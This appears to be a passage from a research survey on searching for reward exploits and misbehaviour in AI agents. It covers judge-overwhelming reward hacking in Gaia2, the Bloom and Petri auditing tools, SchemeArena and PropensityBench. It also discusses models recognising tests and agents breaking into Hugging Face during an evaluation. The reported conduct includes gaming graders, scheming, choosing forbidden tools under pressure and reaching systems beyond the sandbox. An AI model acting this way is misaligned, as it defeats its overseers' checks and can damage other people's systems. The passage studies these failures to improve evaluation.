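Reference answers don't remove the problem if a language model has to compare them with free text. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, contacts and other apps. People annotated each scenario with the actions a successful agent must take. The verifier compares only actions that change something, such as sending an email, and ignores reading and searching. It requires an exact match for fields like the ID of the email the agent answers. For the text of a message, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent to the annotated one.

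In the search scenarios, the agent has to find a fact and send it to the user, so success depends on a single message. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to pass without an answer by filling its message with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge. In one case, the user asked which contact they had the most events with. The agent replied with a long chain of template commands to count events and compare the totals. It never named a contact, but the judge accepted the message.

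They repaired the verifier by adding a task-independent check on the message's style. This stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments, and they report no further reward hacking. They do not report how often the agent had used the exploit. A style check can reject a message full of code, but it might not stop a fluent message with the wrong name.

The usual ways of validating a grader would probably have missed this flaw. Froger and colleagues also tested their verifier by altering the annotated actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, but they note that such tests catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the verifier agreed with people 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were real successes. A judge that received the whole run and all the criteria at once agreed only 72% of the time, and 53% of the runs it accepted were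 real successes. But those runs came from models doing the benchmark, not from an agent trained against the verifier, and a grader that is right about almost every ordinary run can still fail on the unusual messages that an agent discovers in training.

### Test situations written from a description

The methods so far start from a task and look for exploits. Researchers can also start from a description of bad behaviour and have a language model invent situations in which it might occur. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that does this in four stages. For example, a developer might worry that a support agent judged by how many tickets it closes will close them without helping anyone.

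1. *Understanding.* A model reads the developer's description, with example transcripts if there are any, and works out what to measure and how the behaviour might appear.
2. *Ideation.* It writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and the tools available. In one, a customer might stop replying just before the weekly count.
3. *Rollout.* Another model plays the customer and the ticketing system, and adapts to what the agent does. The run ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
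4. *Judgment.* A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool for broader exploration. A person writes a short seed instruction, and an auditing model carries it out with the model under test. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write the start of the tested model's reply. In the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to find a behaviour and then Bloom, which does not rewind conversations or start the tested model's replies, to measure how often it occurs.

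Both tools use a description of the failure, whereas Uesato and colleagues needed a failure label. A description is more flexible than a rule, which has to name an event. For example, "the agent meets its target in a way that defeats the target's purpose" covers exploits that the developer has never imagined. But the judge has to decide what the purpose was, and its decision is the only independent check.

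Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that no ground truth exists for how often a model shows a given behaviour, so they gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways and tested whether Bloom could tell them from unaltered models. It succeeded for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' own on 40 transcripts they had scored by hand. These tests show that Bloom can detect a behaviour that the researchers already know how to describe. They are weaker evidence for its ability to detect subtle cases, since a model instructed to behave oddly tends to do so openly.

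The result also depends on which model runs the conversations. For one odd behaviour, unaltered and altered models differed by about 6 points with Claude Opus 4.1 but by only 1 point with GPT-5. An elicitation rate therefore depends on the models that wrote and ran the test as well as the model being tested, much as Rajan's rates depended on the attacker.

### Realism and solvability

A generated situation is useful only if the agent could encounter something like it and could do the task honestly. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) assembled 904 scenarios, some from Bloom, some from Petri and some written by hand. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, including whether a model preserves the intended reward signal. People with experience of AI tasks rated 100 of the scenarios from 1 to 5, with five raters per scenario.

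| Dimension | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The user's intent is clear | 4.35 |
| It is important for AI to handle this well | 4.23 |
| The scenario tests the behaviour it claims to test | 4.17 |
| The exchange feels natural | 3.91 |
| The situation is likely in real use | 3.86 |

Petrova and Burden average all five rows into an overall realism score of 4.10. Only the last two rows concern realism in the ordinary sense, and they average about 3.9. The researchers attribute the lower plausibility to deliberate attacks, such as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

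They also compared their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with people on 50 scenarios. The overall scores agreed well, with a correlation of 0.84, but the judge and the people rarely selected the same items from the list of possible failures (F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer can use such a judge to compare models, but needs to know what went wrong to repair a reward.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) generated 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless task and may also have a hidden reason to pursue something else. An agent can complete the stated task and still defeat its purpose, for instance by putting a security vulnerability in the code it delivers. The researchers intended every task to be solvable honestly, so that agents would not misbehave simply because the task was impossible.

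A judge model rated the realism of 200 scenarios at 3.21 out of 4 on average. People then rated 40 scenarios with the same rubric. They gave high marks to the setting (3.83) and the agent's role (3.88), but only 2.70 to whether the task was solvable and 2.93 to whether the tools suited it. Ruan and colleagues describe the human ratings as consistent with the model's and name solvability and the choice of tools as areas to improve. Solvability matters most in a search for exploits because, as with Codex and the faulty tests, an agent may cheat when it has no honest way to pass. A high rate of misbehaviour in these scenarios may therefore partly reflect how many of them are broken.

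The way Ruan and colleagues selected scenarios adds to the uncertainty. They kept a scenario only if a judge decided that at least one tested model had schemed in it. This filter is reasonable for a stress test, but it also keeps scenarios where the judge mistakenly saw scheming. The judge was Qwen3-32B, which had also helped write the scenarios, acted as one of the agents and given the realism ratings.

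*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios in which a permitted tool and a forbidden one lead to the same result. The agent is explicitly warned about the harm the forbidden tool would do, but the permitted tool is designed to always return an error. An agent that respects the warning therefore cannot finish the task, and should give up or report the fault. The check is simple because a program can detect which tool the agent called.

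Under pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the forbidden tool in 79% of cases. o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tools had harmless-sounding names, even though the warnings stayed in place. Like planted loopholes, these scenarios measure a model's willingness to misbehave but cannot reveal unknown flaws.

### Models that recognise a test

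A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so a search would undercount its failures. Generated tests may be especially easy to recognise, because the auditing model has to invent the system prompt, the tools and any code that the tested model sees. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make its audits more realistic. When Anthropic handed Petri over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, it described a later add-on called Dish, which runs the test with the model's real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in deployment.

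Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic tested the effect of giving the auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual deployments. In audits for reward hacking, these materials raised the "realism win rate", a score of how realistic the audits looked, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of hacking did not change significantly.

That result has at least two possible explanations. Recognising a test may make little difference to whether these models game a reward, which would support relying on older audits. Or the models may still have recognised the improved audits often enough to keep behaving cautiously, since a score of 32.8% leaves much room for improvement. An audit that no model could distinguish from real use would settle the question, but nobody has built one yet.

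A model's beliefs about monitoring can also change its behaviour in unexpected directions. In SchemeArena, several closed models schemed more when only their actions were monitored than when nothing was. Developers therefore cannot assume that tests always make a model look safer than it is.

### Effects outside the test environment

Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. The developers had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and hundreds joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

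A developer who searches for exploits wants an agent to investigate its scorer, and the hacker-fixer loops instruct their attackers to do this. At Hugging Face, an agent's investigation went beyond the environment that the developers had built for it. A capable agent may treat everything it can reach as part of the task, including other people's computers.

SocioHack largely avoids this danger because its strategies are only text given to a simulator. Liu and colleagues also withheld strategies that someone could use against rules now in force. But because the strategies were only simulated, nobody can be sure that they would work in practice. An agent with real tools gives better evidence about a grader but can also do real damage, so containment has to be part of the search's design.

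### Three costs of scale

Running more environments is the easiest part of the search to scale up, but the number of results a person can read does not grow with it. For each of its first four benchmarks, Bloom produced three sets of 100 conversations for each of 16 models, or 19,200 conversations in total, and Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design and generate them. In SocioHack, the main runs on real rules produced about 1,920 strategies, and people checked the simulator's translation of 64. Petrova and Burden had ratings for about one scenario in nine.

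The longer each run takes, the fewer attempts a fixed budget covers. If runs take ten times as long, so that the budget covers 30 attempts instead of 300, the chance of finding an exploit that succeeds in 1% of attempts falls from 95% to 26%. Most of the evidence so far comes from fairly short tasks. A SocioHack strategy is a single piece of writing, and a Gaia2 run ends after at most 200 steps, whereas people now give agents work that takes hours.

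More computation does not make up for a weaker independent check. Suppose agents exploit the reward in 1% of runs, and a judge catches 90% of these exploits but also flags 5% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs, it will flag 90 exploits and 495 honest runs, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. With 100,000 runs, the share is the same, but people have ten times as many flags to read. The 10% of exploits that the judge misses are a greater danger. If they are all of one kind, like the messages full of code in Gaia2, an agent in training will receive full reward for them every time and learn to produce more.
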